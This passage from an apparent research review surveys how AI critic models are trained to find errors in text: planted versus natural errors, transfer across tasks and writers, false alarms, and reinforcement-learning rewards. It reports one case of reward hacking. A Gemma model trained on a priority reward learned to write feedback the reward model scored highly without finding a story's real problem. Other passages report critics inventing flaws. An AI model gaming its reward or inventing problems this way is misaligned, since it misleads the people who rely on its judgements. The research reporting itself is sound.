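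The researchers first fine-tuned a small Qwen model on about 2,000 example judgements, mainly to teach it the output format, and then used reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well supervised fine-tuning alone would have worked. The resulting model, Critic-4B, can reason in words before it answers "True" or "False", but the researchers scored only the answer, so we also don't know whether it could explain the errors to a reader.

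The test used answers by three models to questions from three datasets. Critic-4B had an F1 score of 78.2%, compared with 69.5% for the untrained model, and it improved on every combination of model and dataset. Critic-4B-Synthetic improved most on answers from the model or the dataset used in training. It did worse than the untrained model on questions about financial reports and on answers by Llama 4 Scout.

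Sonnet labelled both Critic-4B's training data and the test answers, so Critic-4B may have had the advantage of learning what Sonnet labels as an error. That doesn't easily explain why the synthetic version did worse than a model with no training. Yang and colleagues suspect that the synthetic version learned biases specific to the planted errors.

One such bias could come from how they filtered the data. They kept a planted error only if it changed the final answer when a Qwen model tried the question again, so the synthetic version was trained mainly on errors that affected the answer. Natural errors are often harmless. When the same Qwen model made an error on the original table questions, it still reached the right result 46.9% of the time.

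Critic-4B's verdicts also helped models improve their answers. The researchers had models rewrite parts of their answers until the critic accepted them or the models reached a limit. This raised one DeepSeek model's accuracy on a dataset of table questions from 54.8% to 61.7%.

### Planted errors that match the real ones

In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) matched planted errors to natural ones unusually well and still found large drops in performance on the natural ones. They worked with arithmetic and simple Sudoku puzzles, where a program can check every step. They were teaching three small models to correct themselves, which is a harder test of a critic's skill than checking someone else's work.

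The researchers studied the mistakes models made when multiplying four-digit numbers and wrote a program to imitate them, for example by carrying a digit wrongly. They planted errors in 20% of the worked solutions used for training and followed each error with the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. They computed the loss on the sentence and the correction but not on the error.

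To check how well the planted errors matched natural ones, they collected 100 natural errors from each model and had the program generate 10,000 planted ones for each. Between 95% and 99% of the natural errors appeared digit for digit among the planted ones. The frequencies also matched fairly well, at least for Qwen. For about 70% of Qwen's errors, the program had a more than 15% chance of producing exactly the same wrong step.

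They then gave the trained models solutions that stopped right after an error. The natural errors came from versions of the same models trained only on correct solutions.

| Model and task | What the researchers measured | Planted errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, multiplication | Noticed the error | 100% | 78% |
| Qwen, multiplication | Corrected the error | 99% | 40% |
| Gemma, multiplication | Noticed the error | 83% | 20% |
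| Qwen, Sudoku | Noticed the error | 94% | 8% |

When Qwen failed to correct a natural multiplication error, it repeated the original mistake a quarter of the time. The training improved final accuracy in multiplication by less than five percentage points. In Sudoku, two of the three models improved by about ten points and the third did not improve.

Checking a multiplication step may be as hard as doing it, so Wu and colleagues also tested Sudoku, where spotting a wrong move is much easier than finding a right one. The drop was even larger in Sudoku, so difficult checking can't be the whole explanation. But they measured the match between planted and natural errors only for multiplication, so some of the Sudoku drop may come from planting the wrong kinds of error.

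### Why the skill fails to transfer

One possible cause is that planting an error leaves traces that give it away without checking. A checker can reject "Charlton coach Bordeaux" because a city can't coach a football team. Language models also leave traces. When Wu and colleagues tried using them to plant errors, the models often wrote that they were making a mistake, or made implausible ones. The FlawedFictions stories have a similar weakness, because GPT-4-turbo rewrote only the flawed versions.

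Artefacts probably contributed to the gap between 90% and 75% in the CNN/DailyMail tests, but those tests can't separate their effect from that of other differences between planted and natural errors. Hiding the article from the checker would be more informative, because a checker that still found the planted errors would have to be relying on traces of how they were made. Artefacts are a poor explanation for Wu and colleagues' multiplication results, because a planted error that matches a natural one digit for digit contains no such trace.

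Another possible cause is that planted errors differ from real ones in kind or frequency. The XSum results support this most clearly, because the rules couldn't produce the most common errors in XSum summaries. Training on the wrong overall share of flawed texts also hurts performance, but is easier to fix. Half of FactCC's training data was flawed, while only 14% of the summaries in its human-labelled validation set contained errors. Suppose a checker catches 75% of flawed texts and wrongly flags 25% of sound ones. Its precision is 75% when half the texts are flawed, but when 14% are, its precision falls to 33% and its F1 score is about 0.46. This helps explain why FactCC's F1 score was only 0.51 despite a balanced accuracy of 74%.

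If t is the share of flawed texts in training and r the share in actual use, researchers can correct the model's score by converting it to odds:

Corrected odds = odds × [r / (1 − r)] / [t / (1 − t)]

A score of 0.75 means odds of 3 to 1. With t = 0.5 and r = 0.14, the corrected odds are about 0.49 to 1, or a probability of 33%. Researchers can also match the share of errors in the training data to the real share when they create the data. *Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summarization Models* (2020) planted errors in 30% of its training summaries for this reason. Neither method helps with a kind of error that never appears in the training data.

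FAVA's planted errors had very different frequencies from natural ones, with about seven times as many wrong relations as the largest Llama 2 model produced. FAVA still transferred fairly well to natural errors, so mismatched frequencies don't prevent this transfer if every kind of error is represented.

Wu and colleagues favour the remaining explanation, that natural errors fit their context too well for the model to detect. Their program chose where to put an error largely at random, whereas a model makes errors where the wrong step looks right to it. Planted errors can therefore match the overall mix of natural errors without appearing in the same contexts.

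If a model gives a random planted error a probability of 0.001, its loss on that step, −log p, is 6.9, so the step stands out. A natural error is often the step to which the model gives the highest probability. If that probability is 0.6, the loss is only 0.5. A model trained on planted errors can learn to flag low-probability steps, and this rule fails on the model's own mistakes. Learning this rule would also explain why Qwen sometimes wrote that there was a mistake and then repeated the same wrong step. This account fits Phan and colleagues' reasoning models, which often recovered from inserted arithmetic errors but rarely from their own.

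*HalluGen* (2025), a study of image restoration, found a similar pattern. Its detector, trained only on planted errors, had an AUROC of 0.91 on planted errors that contradicted the original measurement, 0.77 on planted errors consistent with it, and 0.73 on real errors. In both images and text, an error is harder to detect when it is compatible with the available evidence.

If this explanation is right, training on planted errors should work better for a separate critic than for one that, like OpenAI's, checks its own summaries. But a separate critic still needs enough knowledge to check the claims. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) trained classifiers on models' activations and found that these could detect errors in other models' text, but did worse on text from larger models. This is probably because a smaller model may not have learned enough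 to judge a larger one's claims.

### When planted errors worked

The most encouraging result concerns false claims that peer reviewers make about scientific papers. *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) trained a Qwen model to detect such claims using only errors that a language model had planted. In a test on 1,161 real reviews from another conference, the model found all 20 false claims that people had identified.

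The planted errors were realistic partly because the researchers started from reviews that people had written and changed individual sentences, keeping the reviewer's style. Each error also had to suit the sentence's role in the review. For example, they preferred to put wrong numbers in sentences about experiments, where numbers are common, rather than in sentences about clarity. They worked from a detailed list of error types, which covered many ways of misreporting a paper, and used another check to remove edits that didn't change the meaning.

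Lin and colleagues also tested for artefacts by having two other models plant the errors in the test data. The detector's F1 score for finding errors changed by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average, so it hadn't just learned to spot one model's artefacts. All three models might leave some of the same artefacts, but the real reviews are a better check for this because nobody planted errors in them.

The detector found all 20 errors, but with so few, its true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 86%. It also flagged 22.1% of the sound cases. If that rate applies to whole reviews, it raised about 250 false alarms while finding the 20 errors, and only about 7% of its warnings were right. Lin and colleagues found that some false alarms occurred when a reviewer quoted an exaggerated claim from the paper and the detector treated it as the reviewer's own. They also acknowledge that natural errors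 may involve more complex failures of reasoning than a change to one sentence can imitate.

FactCC on CNN/DailyMail and the peer-review detector learned from errors in the same kind of text they would later check. That seems to help, but it wasn't enough for FactCC on XSum. The peer-review errors also covered many more types than simple swaps do, and a language model had fitted them to the surrounding text.

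Researchers can avoid some of these problems by making natural errors more likely instead of writing errors themselves. Belikova and Rykov call the results semi-natural. To build PsiloQA, one dataset they describe, researchers withheld the text that a model needs to answer a question, so the model tends to make something up. Because the error comes from the model, it should fit the context better than a random swap. But the data over-represents errors caused by missing text, so a critic would see few of the mistakes that models make when they have the text.

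Collecting more natural errors isn't always possible. *OptArgus* (2026), which tests a detector of errors in mathematical models of planning problems, collected natural errors from 13 language models on 484 problems. It left out GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro because they would have made too few mistakes to study. As language models improve, their remaining errors become harder to collect and more important to catch, so developers may have to keep planting errors even where natural ones would make better training data.

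## From one kind of text to another

A critic that finds real errors in news summaries may still be useless for short stories. A story may be much longer than anything in the critic's training data. Criticising it is also a different task, because there is no source to check it against. Finally, its author may make different mistakes from a model that writes summaries. Any of these differences could make a critic fail, and most studies change several at once.

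### Longer passages and other genres

OpenAI trained its 2022 critic on passages of up to 2,048 tokens. Saunders and colleagues noticed no loss of quality when they used it on reviewers' passages of 2,048 to 3,840 tokens, but they did not run a controlled test. Such a test would keep a summary and its flaw the same and vary only the amount of other text around the relevant lines of the passage.

The observation also provides little evidence about long stories, because the summaries stayed short even when the passages were longer, and the longest passage was less than twice the training limit. In Li, Guo and colleagues' long stories, geographical errors were, on average, 31% of the text away from the facts they contradicted. In an 8,000-word story, that is about 2,500 words, longer than any passage in the critic's training data.

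There is even less evidence on genre. Saunders and colleagues reported results for all their source texts together. They did not train a critic on summaries of stories and test it on summaries of Wikipedia articles, or the other way round. Someone could sort the released training passages by genre and try this with fairly little work. But this would test only a change of genre, since the critic would still be comparing a summary with its source.

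### A new task

The clearest tests on new tasks come from mathematics. In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) trained critics only on maths problems but also tested them on programming and science questions. They first fine-tuned two models on about 10,000 critiques by a larger model, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts and critiques that led to successful revisions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after one round of criticism and revision. AIME is an American mathematics competition.

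| Answering model and critic | AIME 2025 | Olympiad maths | Programming | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no critic | 14.4 | 45.8 | 18.9 | 19.5 |
| Qwen, untrained critic | 14.5 | 45.8 | 20.9 | 19.5 |
| Qwen, supervised critic | 15.0 | 46.6 | 21.5 | 19.2 |
| Qwen, critic with reinforcement learning | 21.2 | 55.7 | 22.9 | 20.0 |
| DeepSeek, no critic | 49.1 | 77.7 | 51.0 | 58.7 |
| DeepSeek, untrained critic | 50.0 | 78.8 | 52.4 | 57.7 |
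| DeepSeek, supervised critic | 51.3 | 78.7 | 52.3 | 58.0 |
| DeepSeek, critic with reinforcement learning | 56.3 | 80.3 | 54.1 | 59.3 |

On the new tasks, programming and science, critics trained only with supervised fine-tuning were within 0.6 points of the untrained ones. But even on the maths problems they were at most 1.3 points better, so there was little improvement to carry over.

With reinforcement learning, some of the benefit did carry over. Compared with the untrained critics, these critics added 6.7 and 6.3 points on AIME, 2.0 and 1.7 on programming, and 0.5 and 1.6 on science. The gains on programming may have been smaller because most of the skill was specific to maths, or because answers to programming problems are harder to improve through criticism. Tang and colleagues did not train a critic on programming for comparison, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

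Xi and colleagues report a similar pattern for the critic they trained with reinforcement learning. The critic improved results by 9.02% on the kinds of task in its training data and by 5.70% on others. Du and colleagues found a much smaller benefit. On Feedback Bench, a separate collection of answers with its own scoring criteria, training raised the correlation between a Qwen model's scores and the reference scores only from 0.752 to 0.756, compared with 0.956 for a trained model on their own data. The test measured only the scores, so the written critiques may have improved more or less than this.

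The few results on ordinary text are not very encouraging. The general-purpose critic Shepherd helped much less with revising summaries than a critic trained for that task, and the two models that imitated human critiques in *EnGRICH* became worse at predicting which stories readers prefer.

A benchmark with many tasks can show where a critic struggles, but it doesn't measure transfer unless researchers keep some tasks out of training. *CRITICEVAL* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested 35 models on nine tasks, including summarisation, translation, maths and programming, but has no separate task for stories or encyclopedia articles. It covers four abilities: criticising one answer, comparing two, correcting an answer, and judging somebody else's critique. GPT-4 graded the written critiques by comparing them with reference critiques that people had checked.

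Models were worse at criticising maths and programming answers than answers to the other tasks, but better at judging critiques of them. They were also worse at criticising good answers than bad ones. A critic could therefore do worse on a new task only because the test answers are better. To rule this out, researchers would have to match the quality of the answers across tasks or compare the critic with one trained on the new task.

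### Critiques borrowed from another subject

Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *CritICL*, made that comparison without training a critic. They collected wrong answers from small models and had GPT-4o-mini critique each one and label the type of mistake. They then included up to five of these critiques in the prompt when they asked a larger model a new question. The critiques concerned other questions, so they could serve only as warnings about mistakes the larger model might make.

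Critiques of maths answers helped most with maths, and critiques of science answers helped most with science. But each kind also helped with the other subject:

| Questions | Five ordinary examples | Critiques from the other subject | Critiques from the same subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 56.3% | 58.4% | 59.7% |
| Science | 68.6% | 72.6% | 74.4% |

One way to express this is as the share of the benefit that survives the change of subject:

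Retained share = (other-subject score − baseline) / (same-subject score − baseline)

With the ordinary examples as the baseline, the share of the benefit retained is 2.1/3.4, or about 0.6, for maths and 4.0/5.8, or about 0.7, for science. The maths figure depends heavily on the baseline. Critiques of maths answers that the researchers had not matched to the model's likely mistakes already gave about 57.3%, and against that baseline the science critiques retained only about half of the benefit. The maths average also includes a small competition dataset whose scores have a margin of error of more than four points, so even the gap between 58.4% and 59.7% could be noise.

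The researchers suggest that some mistakes, such as skipping a logical step or overlooking a constraint, occur in both subjects, while others, such as misapplying a formula, are more specific to one subject. Something similar could be true of texts. A summary can contradict its source, a story can contradict an earlier scene, and an encyclopedia article can contradict another article. Other flaws, such as a dull character in a story, have no counterpart in a summary.

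### New types of error

A critic may also meet a type of error that its training data left out, even if the task stays the same. In *ToolCritic*, Hamad, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model to check assistants that use external programs, or tools, to book tickets, for example. They defined eight types of error. One is choosing the wrong tool, such as searching for flights when the user wants a bus from Vancouver to Seattle. Another is using a tool too early, such as searching for buses on a date the user never gave.

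Claude 3.5 Sonnet planted 300 errors of each type in correct conversations and explained each one. The critic learned to name the type of error and reproduce the explanation, or to write "no error" for a correct conversation. It found about 90% of the planted errors held out from training, and about 80% of its reports were correct.

The critic also helped with natural errors by models that had not written its training data. With its feedback, Claude 3 Sonnet completed 27.9% of conversations without a serious tool error, up from 14.2%. When the feedback gave only a general description of the error type, the figure was 20.0%. The critic's specific explanations therefore helped, so it had learned more than how to sort errors into eight types.

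The study doesn't show whether the critic can find new types of error. People who checked its work on 100 conversations found no errors outside the eight types, which suggests that the list was thorough but also means that the critic wasn't tested on any others. The researchers could have trained it on seven types and tested it on the eighth. Rule-trained checkers did poorly on XSum's invented details, which suggests that the critic could do poorly on such a test.

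Hamad and colleagues trained their critic on 40 tools and explicitly do not claim that it works with unfamiliar ones. They give only a few examples of applying it to other tools without retraining, in which it could sometimes recognise a broad pattern of error. But a critic also has to know what a tool requires to say that an assistant gave it the wrong information.

### A new author

Some skill carries over between writers when the task stays the same. Critic-4B, for example, learned from one model's errors and improved on answers by all three models in its test. But a critic can become outdated as writers improve.

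In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied this with models that choose the better of two answers, a simpler task than writing a critique. They trained some of these judges on answers by weaker models, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of maths problems, and others on answers by stronger models, which solved 42% to 50%. They then tested both groups on both kinds of answer.

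On the maths problems, every judge trained on weak writers was less accurate on strong ones, and, with one exception, the judges trained on strong writers were less accurate on weak ones. The judges seem to have learned something about the writers in their training data, since the greater difficulty of judging good answers could by itself explain only the first result.

Judges transferred better from strong writers to weak ones than from weak to strong. Judges trained on strong writers did about as well on weak answers as judges trained on those answers. When judges trained on weak writers had to assess strong answers, retraining on strong writers improved accuracy by up to 7.6 percentage points, though only slightly when the researchers used supervised fine-tuning alone. Critiques of the best available model's text may therefore be better training data for a critic that has to work on several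 writers.

Nearly all the judges also did worse on questions that weren't in their training data, even when the answers came from familiar writers. A test that reuses passages or questions from training would therefore make a critic look better than it is.

A critic can sometimes help a model stronger than the one it trained on. Tang and colleagues had one of their maths critics filter solutions from QwQ, a larger reasoning model, discarding those it marked as wrong, and then took the most common answer among the rest. With 32 solutions per problem, accuracy was 1.5 points higher than with an ordinary vote and 1.1 points higher than when QwQ filtered its own solutions.

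### Critics trained for one writer

Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of author transfer in open-ended writing, in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*. They trained critics with reinforcement learning to help one particular writing model. The writer drafts a text, the critic comments on it, and the writer revises it. A judge model then gives a score from 1 to 10, based on whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the writer followed it, and whether that aspect of the text improved.

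The researchers also trained the writer to produce text more like its successful revisions. In the full method, they alternated between training the critic and training the writer, so that the critic could adapt as the writer changed. After three rounds, the writer's score on a writing benchmark rose from 72.33 to 76.72. With the same amount of training but no alternation, it reached 75.96.

To test transfer, they trained three critics from the same starting model, each for a different writer. They then used each critic, without alternation, to improve the same writer, Qwen3-8B.

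| Critic trained for | Qwen3-8B's score | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B itself | 75.96 | 3.63 |
| Qwen3-4B, a smaller model from the same family | 75.08 | 2.75 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from another family | 74.62 | 2.29 |

The critics trained for other writers kept 76% and 63% of the benefit. These figures probably overstate how much of their training carried over, because the comparison has no untrained critic of the same size. A much larger model with no training as a critic produced an improvement of 3.08, more than either of these critics. Revision alone also accounts for some of the improvement. When Qwen3-8B revised its drafts without further training, its score rose by 0.97 with no critique and by 2.78 with critiques from the critic trained for it. Critiques written for other texts raised the score by only 0.55, so it clearly mattered that a critique was about the text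 being revised.

It is also unclear whether the matched critic had learned which flaws its writer, Qwen3-8B, tends to produce or which instructions that writer can follow. In another experiment, Kim and colleagues gave larger and smaller models identical critiques, and the larger models followed them more closely and improved their texts more. A critic trained to suit a small model may therefore avoid advice that a human writer could easily use.

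Wu, He and colleagues' borrowed critiques also helped less when the mistakes came from another model family. A large Qwen model gained a little over half as much from critiques of Llama models' mistakes as from critiques of smaller Qwen models' mistakes, and the result was almost the same with the families reversed. The most common types of mistake were much more similar within a family than between the two families.

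### The experiment that is missing

No published study appears to have trained critics separately on summaries, stories and encyclopedia articles and tested each on all three. In a simple design, researchers would fine-tune three copies of one model on equal numbers of critiques, one copy for each kind of text, and run all three on every test set. Three of the nine results would show how well a model critiques the kind of text it was trained on, and the other six would show how well its training transfers to another kind.

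Most of the work would go into keeping other things equal. At first, the same models should write all the texts, at similar lengths. Otherwise, a critic trained on model-written summaries might fail on Wikipedia because the author had changed. The researchers could then repeat the test with longer texts and new authors, changing one thing at a time. They would also have to give every critic the same search results for the articles.

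The test set should include both texts with natural flaws that people have already identified and sound texts. A critic that objects to everything could otherwise seem to transfer perfectly, so researchers should compare the critics at the same false alarm rate. People would judge whether each critique describes a known flaw.

Comparing the trained critics with two other models would make the results easier to interpret. One is the original model without fine-tuning, given a few examples of the format. The other is a copy fine-tuned on real critiques paired with the wrong texts, which could learn the style of a critique but not how to find a flaw. If this copy improved as much on new kinds of text as the properly trained critics did, only the style would have carried over.

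The retained share can summarise each of the six results on new texts. Suppose the original model's critiques mention 40% of the flaws in stories, the story critic's 60% and the summary critic's 50%. The summary critic has gained 10 percentage points and the story critic 20, so the retained share is one half. This calculation works only if training on stories clearly helps with stories. If the story critic reached only 41%, a random difference of one percentage point in the summary critic's result could move the share from zero to one.

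Finding flaws could reasonably be called a general skill if every critic kept at least half of the benefit on both new kinds of text and clearly beat the copy trained on mismatched critiques. The threshold of half is arbitrary, but the skill should carry over in all six cases, because critics that transferred it only between summaries and articles might just have learned to compare a statement with another passage. The researchers should also report each type of flaw separately. Contradictions seem the most likely to transfer because they occur in all three kinds of text, and a critic that could find only contradictions in new texts would have a narrower skill.

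Each test set would need a few hundred flaws. With 400 flaws, the difference between 40% and 50% is nearly three times its standard error, but with 100 it is only about 1.4 times. Semnani and colleagues' collection of 331 Wikipedia contradictions is almost large enough. For stories, contradictions and missing events would be sensible flaws to start with, because their labels depend less on taste.

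## False alarms, nitpicks and training beyond imitation

A critic that objects to every text will miss few flaws, but many of its objections will be wrong. Training by imitation does little to prevent this, because the loss depends only on the probability of the words in the example critique, and the critiques that the model would write itself are never scored. If the model gives the next word of the example a probability of 0.3, the loss on that word is about 1.2, whether the remaining 0.7 goes to a different correct critique or to a made-up one.

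A critic can invent a flaw in a sound text, pick a trivial flaw over a serious one, or make a true but unhelpful point. One of the random samples in Saunders and colleagues concerns a summary of measures against the coronavirus in Los Angeles. The summary claims that the city was using a Navy hospital ship to move people away from hotspots, and one critique correctly points out that this isn't in the article. Another reads "The response contains a lot of unnecessary information". The labeller accepted it as helpful, although it doesn't specify what to cut. The labeller rejected a third, "This is inaccurate and should be omitted", which doesn't identify what is inaccurate.

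### When flaws are rare

False alarms matter most when few texts are flawed. Suppose a critic reads 1,000 texts, of which 50 contain a flaw. It finds the flaw in 80% of the flawed texts and wrongly criticises 10% of the sound ones. It then writes 40 true critiques and 95 false ones, so only about 30% of its critiques are true. In general:

Share of critiques that are true = r·h / [r·h + (1 − r)·f]

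Here r is the share of texts that are flawed, h is the share of flawed texts in which the critic finds the flaw, and f is the share of sound texts that it criticises.

| Texts that are flawed (r) | Flaws found (h) | Sound texts criticised (f) | Critiques that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 10% | 30% |
| 5% | 100% | 10% | 34% |
| 5% | 80% | 2% | 68% |
| 50% | 80% | 10% | 89% |

Finding every flaw would hardly raise the share of this critic's critiques that are true, but cutting its false alarms to 2% would more than double it. As with FactCC, the same critic looks much better when half the texts are flawed (last row).

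Longer critiques make the problem worse. If a critic writes four comments on every sound text and each has an independent 10% chance of being a false alarm, about 34% of sound texts will receive at least one.

### Gates, rankings and sound examples

Developers can reduce false alarms without giving up supervised training by asking for a critique only if a text's critiqueability score is high enough. Suppose 90% of the flawed texts and 20% of the sound ones score high enough. If the scoring errors are unrelated to the critic's, the critic in the first row of the table will write 36 true critiques and 19 false ones, so 65% will be true. The improvement will probably be smaller if one model both scores and critiques the texts, as in OpenAI's 2022 study, because a passage that leads to a wrong score is likely to lead to a wrong critique too.

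A gate can also block good critiques. McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to detect whether a program contained an inserted bug. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still found the inserted bug about 54% of the time, and a gate based on this classifier would have blocked those critiques.

Ranking several critiques by their helpfulness scores filters out some of the worst ones. But one critique ranks first even when the text is sound, so developers also need a minimum score. The ranking can also favour minor points. In the Los Angeles sample, the critique about the hospital ship scored 0.779, while "The last sentence is irrelevant" scored 0.892. Both are helpful, but the hospital ship critique corrects a false claim. Saunders and colleagues expected that a model trained to predict severity would do better than the helpfulness score.

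They also had people rate the severity of the model's critiques and used the ratings to choose among several summaries. Choosing from four gave better summaries than choosing from two, but choosing from eight may have been worse than choosing from four, though the results are noisy. One explanation is that a larger selection is more likely to include a bad summary whose flaws the critic misses, and that summary then gets chosen.

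Developers can also add sound texts to the training data, but the proportions are hard to get right, as with the summary critics that learned to write "no error" almost every time. Adding sound texts also doesn't guarantee good critiques. When Akyürek and colleagues trained a critic of alphabetised lists, most of the lists in the supervised data were correct and came with the critique "The list is correctly sorted". GPT-3's results were still worse with the critic than without it.

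### Rewarding critiques that lead to better revisions

Reinforcement learning scores critiques that the model has written itself and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The main question is where the score comes from. In RL4F, Akyürek and colleagues' method, it comes from the revision. The critic first learns by imitation. It then criticises GPT-3's answers, GPT-3 revises them, and the critic earns a higher reward the closer the revision is to a correct answer. For lists, the reward is:

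Reward = 1 − (number of word edits needed to correct the list / length of the longer list)

If the revised list lacks one of four words, the reward is 0.75. For summaries, the reward is the average of three ROUGE scores, which measure how many words and phrases a text shares with a human-written summary. The table gives the results of revising GPT-3's answers, including those on OpenAI's released summary data.

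| What GPT-3 received | Lists exactly right | Summaries, average ROUGE |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (first attempt) | 63.7% | not reported |
| Only "Improve the answer." | 65.9% | 50.4 |
| Critique from the supervised critic | 38.9% | 50.1 |
| Critique from the critic with reinforcement learning | 66.1% | 52.0 |
| Correct critique from the dataset | 75.9% | 54.8 |

Akyürek and colleagues say the supervised critic failed on lists because the planted errors didn't resemble GPT-3's own. Reinforcement learning fixed this, because critiques that made GPT-3 spoil a correct list now received a lower reward. But the final critic beat a plain request to improve the answer by only 0.2 points, or two lists out of 1,000. It had a clearer advantage on summaries, though the researchers trained it on the same kind of score they used to test it. They did not evaluate the critiques directly.

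A similar method does not need a correct answer. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) had a model write five revisions for each critique. A judge model compared each revision with the original twice, in both orders, to cancel out any bias toward the first or second text. A critique's utility is its average score over the ten comparisons, with 1 if the judge chose the revision, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it chose the original. Seven wins for the revision, one tie and two losses give a utility of 0.75.

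Training then moves the critic towards a new distribution over critiques:

New probability of c ∝ old probability of c × exp(utility of c / β)

The constant β controls how far the critic may move from its starting point. With β = 0.5, a critique with a utility of 0.8 becomes about 2.7 times as likely relative to one with a utility of 0.3.

Training a small Llama 3 critic for utility raised GPT-4's preference score for revised summaries over the originals from 78.4 to 86.0 out of 100. Revisions made without a critique scored 77.6. Yu and colleagues also trained a critic on a judge model's direct preferences between critiques, and it reached 79.0. When people compared the two trained critics on 200 answers from five tasks, they preferred revisions based on the utility-trained critic's critiques 47.5% of the time and those based on the preference-trained critic's 27.0% of the time. The gap was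 smaller when they compared the critiques, at 38.0% to 29.5%. The preference-trained critic tended to write thorough analyses with vague suggestions, and it sometimes made mistakes. Only 40 of the answers were summaries, and on those the utility-trained critic led in revisions by 12 to 8, which could be chance.

A critique can be false even if the revision is better, since the writer may have ignored it and fixed something else. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* therefore keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique is relevant and useful as guidance. Kim and colleagues tried a reward based only on whether the text improved, another based only on the critique, and the joint score based on the draft, critique and revision together.

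Rewards based only on revisions can also push a critic towards one kind of mistake. In preliminary experiments on maths problems, Xi and colleagues found that one such reward made the critic too conservative, so it encouraged the writer to leave answers alone. A reward for corrections made the critic too aggressive, so it helped fix more wrong answers but was also more likely to spoil right ones.

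*ProCrit* (2026), which trains a critic to help detect sarcasm in posts with images, penalises harmful feedback. The critic's reward is +1 if a wrong answer becomes right, −1 if the revision changes the answer to a wrong one, and 0 otherwise. When the draft is already right, the critic can only lose reward by prompting a change. Imitation has no such penalty. However, this reward requires a known right answer, which researchers don't have for most objections to a story.

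### CriticGPT and invented bugs

McAleese and colleagues used human ratings to train CriticGPT. Contractors inserted a bug into a program, then rated four critiques of the program from 1 to 7 on whether they found the bug, missed other serious problems, or contained nitpicks or made-up problems. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the critiques' overall ranking, then used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

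The inserted bugs made the ratings more reliable. Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques of ordinary code was better, but agreed more when they knew of a specific bug to look for. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse, even on naturally occurring bugs.

CriticGPT found many more inserted bugs than the contractors, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program. On natural bugs, people preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons. But it wrote far more nitpicks and made-up problems than people did, though fewer than ChatGPT. In one published sample, its critique correctly identifies a program's check on file locations as insecure, but also lists opening the file only for reading as a problem.

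Critiques that made more claims were more likely to find a given bug, but also more likely to include a false alarm. To control this trade-off, the researchers generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of:

Reward model's score + λ × number of passages criticised

Different values of λ produced critiques averaging two to five criticised passages. Critiques written with a larger λ find more bugs but also raise more false alarms. The researchers did not know which setting would produce the best training data for an assistant, because testing each one would have required a separate, expensive round of RLHF. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques did better than CriticGPT alone at any of these settings, because they kept most of the real bugs and removed some of the false ones.

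Without this search, CriticGPT made fewer false claims than ChatGPT but could also miss more of the naturally occurring bugs. It had learned not to report kinds of errors that were rare among the inserted bugs.

Flaws were rarer in the test on ChatGPT's supposedly flawless answers, where people confirmed a serious problem in 24% of the answers that the critic had criticised. If 6% of all the answers had such a problem, as the second reviewers' ratings suggest, the critic objected to those answers about five times as often as to the rest:

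(24/76) / (6/94) ≈ 4.9

The true ratio is probably lower, because the second reviewers will have missed some problems too. McAleese and colleagues also found that checking the answers with the highest-scoring critiques first raised the chance of finding a problem and reduced the share of made-up ones.

### Rewards for story feedback

In September 2026, Stahl and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to feedback on stories. They used the human ratings in StoryFeedback to train three small reward models. These predict whether feedback addresses the biggest problem (priority), is specific to the story (specificity), and would improve the story if the writer followed it (actionability). The overall reward is the average of the three.

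For each story, the model being trained writes eight pieces of feedback. Training makes a piece more or less likely according to its advantage:

Advantage = (reward − average reward of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight

Feedback with a reward of 0.8 has an advantage of 1 if the average reward is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.1. The method needs stories and reward models, but no example feedback to imitate.

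Five native English speakers with writing or editing experience then rated 600 pieces of feedback from 1 to 5. Constructiveness was their overall judgement.

| Model | Priority | Specificity | Actionability | Constructiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, prompt only | 4.23 | 4.81 | 3.70 | 3.55 |
| Gemma, all three rewards | 4.24 | 4.85 | 3.96 | 3.69 |
| Gemma, actionability reward only | 4.45 | 4.90 | 4.11 | 4.01 |
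| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompt only | 3.61 | 4.40 | 3.59 | 3.19 |

Rewarding actionability alone improved constructiveness the most, from 3.55 to 4.01. Using all three rewards raised it to only 3.69. Agreement among the raters was low, with an alpha of 0.31, but both improvements are statistically significant.

The priority reward seems to have been the weak point. On test stories from the three collections in the study, the priority reward model's average score rose from 0.67 for the untrained Gemma to 0.87 for the version trained with all three rewards, while people's priority ratings rose by only 0.01. A version trained on priority alone scored higher still with the reward model, but on two of the three collections, a panel of language models ranked its feedback last among the eight versions of Gemma, below even the untrained one. Gemma had apparently learned to write feedback that the reward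 model scored highly even when it didn't identify a story's biggest problem.

None of the three rewards is specifically for accurate feedback. The original raters' question about specificity also asked whether the feedback was valid, so false feedback may lose some reward, but Stahl and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no separate check for validity. This matters because prompted models invent problems in stories. In the paper's example, Doug and Molly find a stray dog, advertise for its owner, find nobody and keep it. Prompting alone produced feedback saying it was unclear why they would post an advertisement if they ended up keeping the dog.

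The researchers point out that only 2.8% of their method's feedback received the lowest constructiveness rating of 1, compared with 3.9% for the untrained Gemma and 10.7% for Gemini. This is only indirect evidence of accuracy, since confusing or generic feedback could also receive a 1. Rewarding actionable suggestions also does little to discourage the model from suggesting changes to a story that is already good.

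### Learning to persuade

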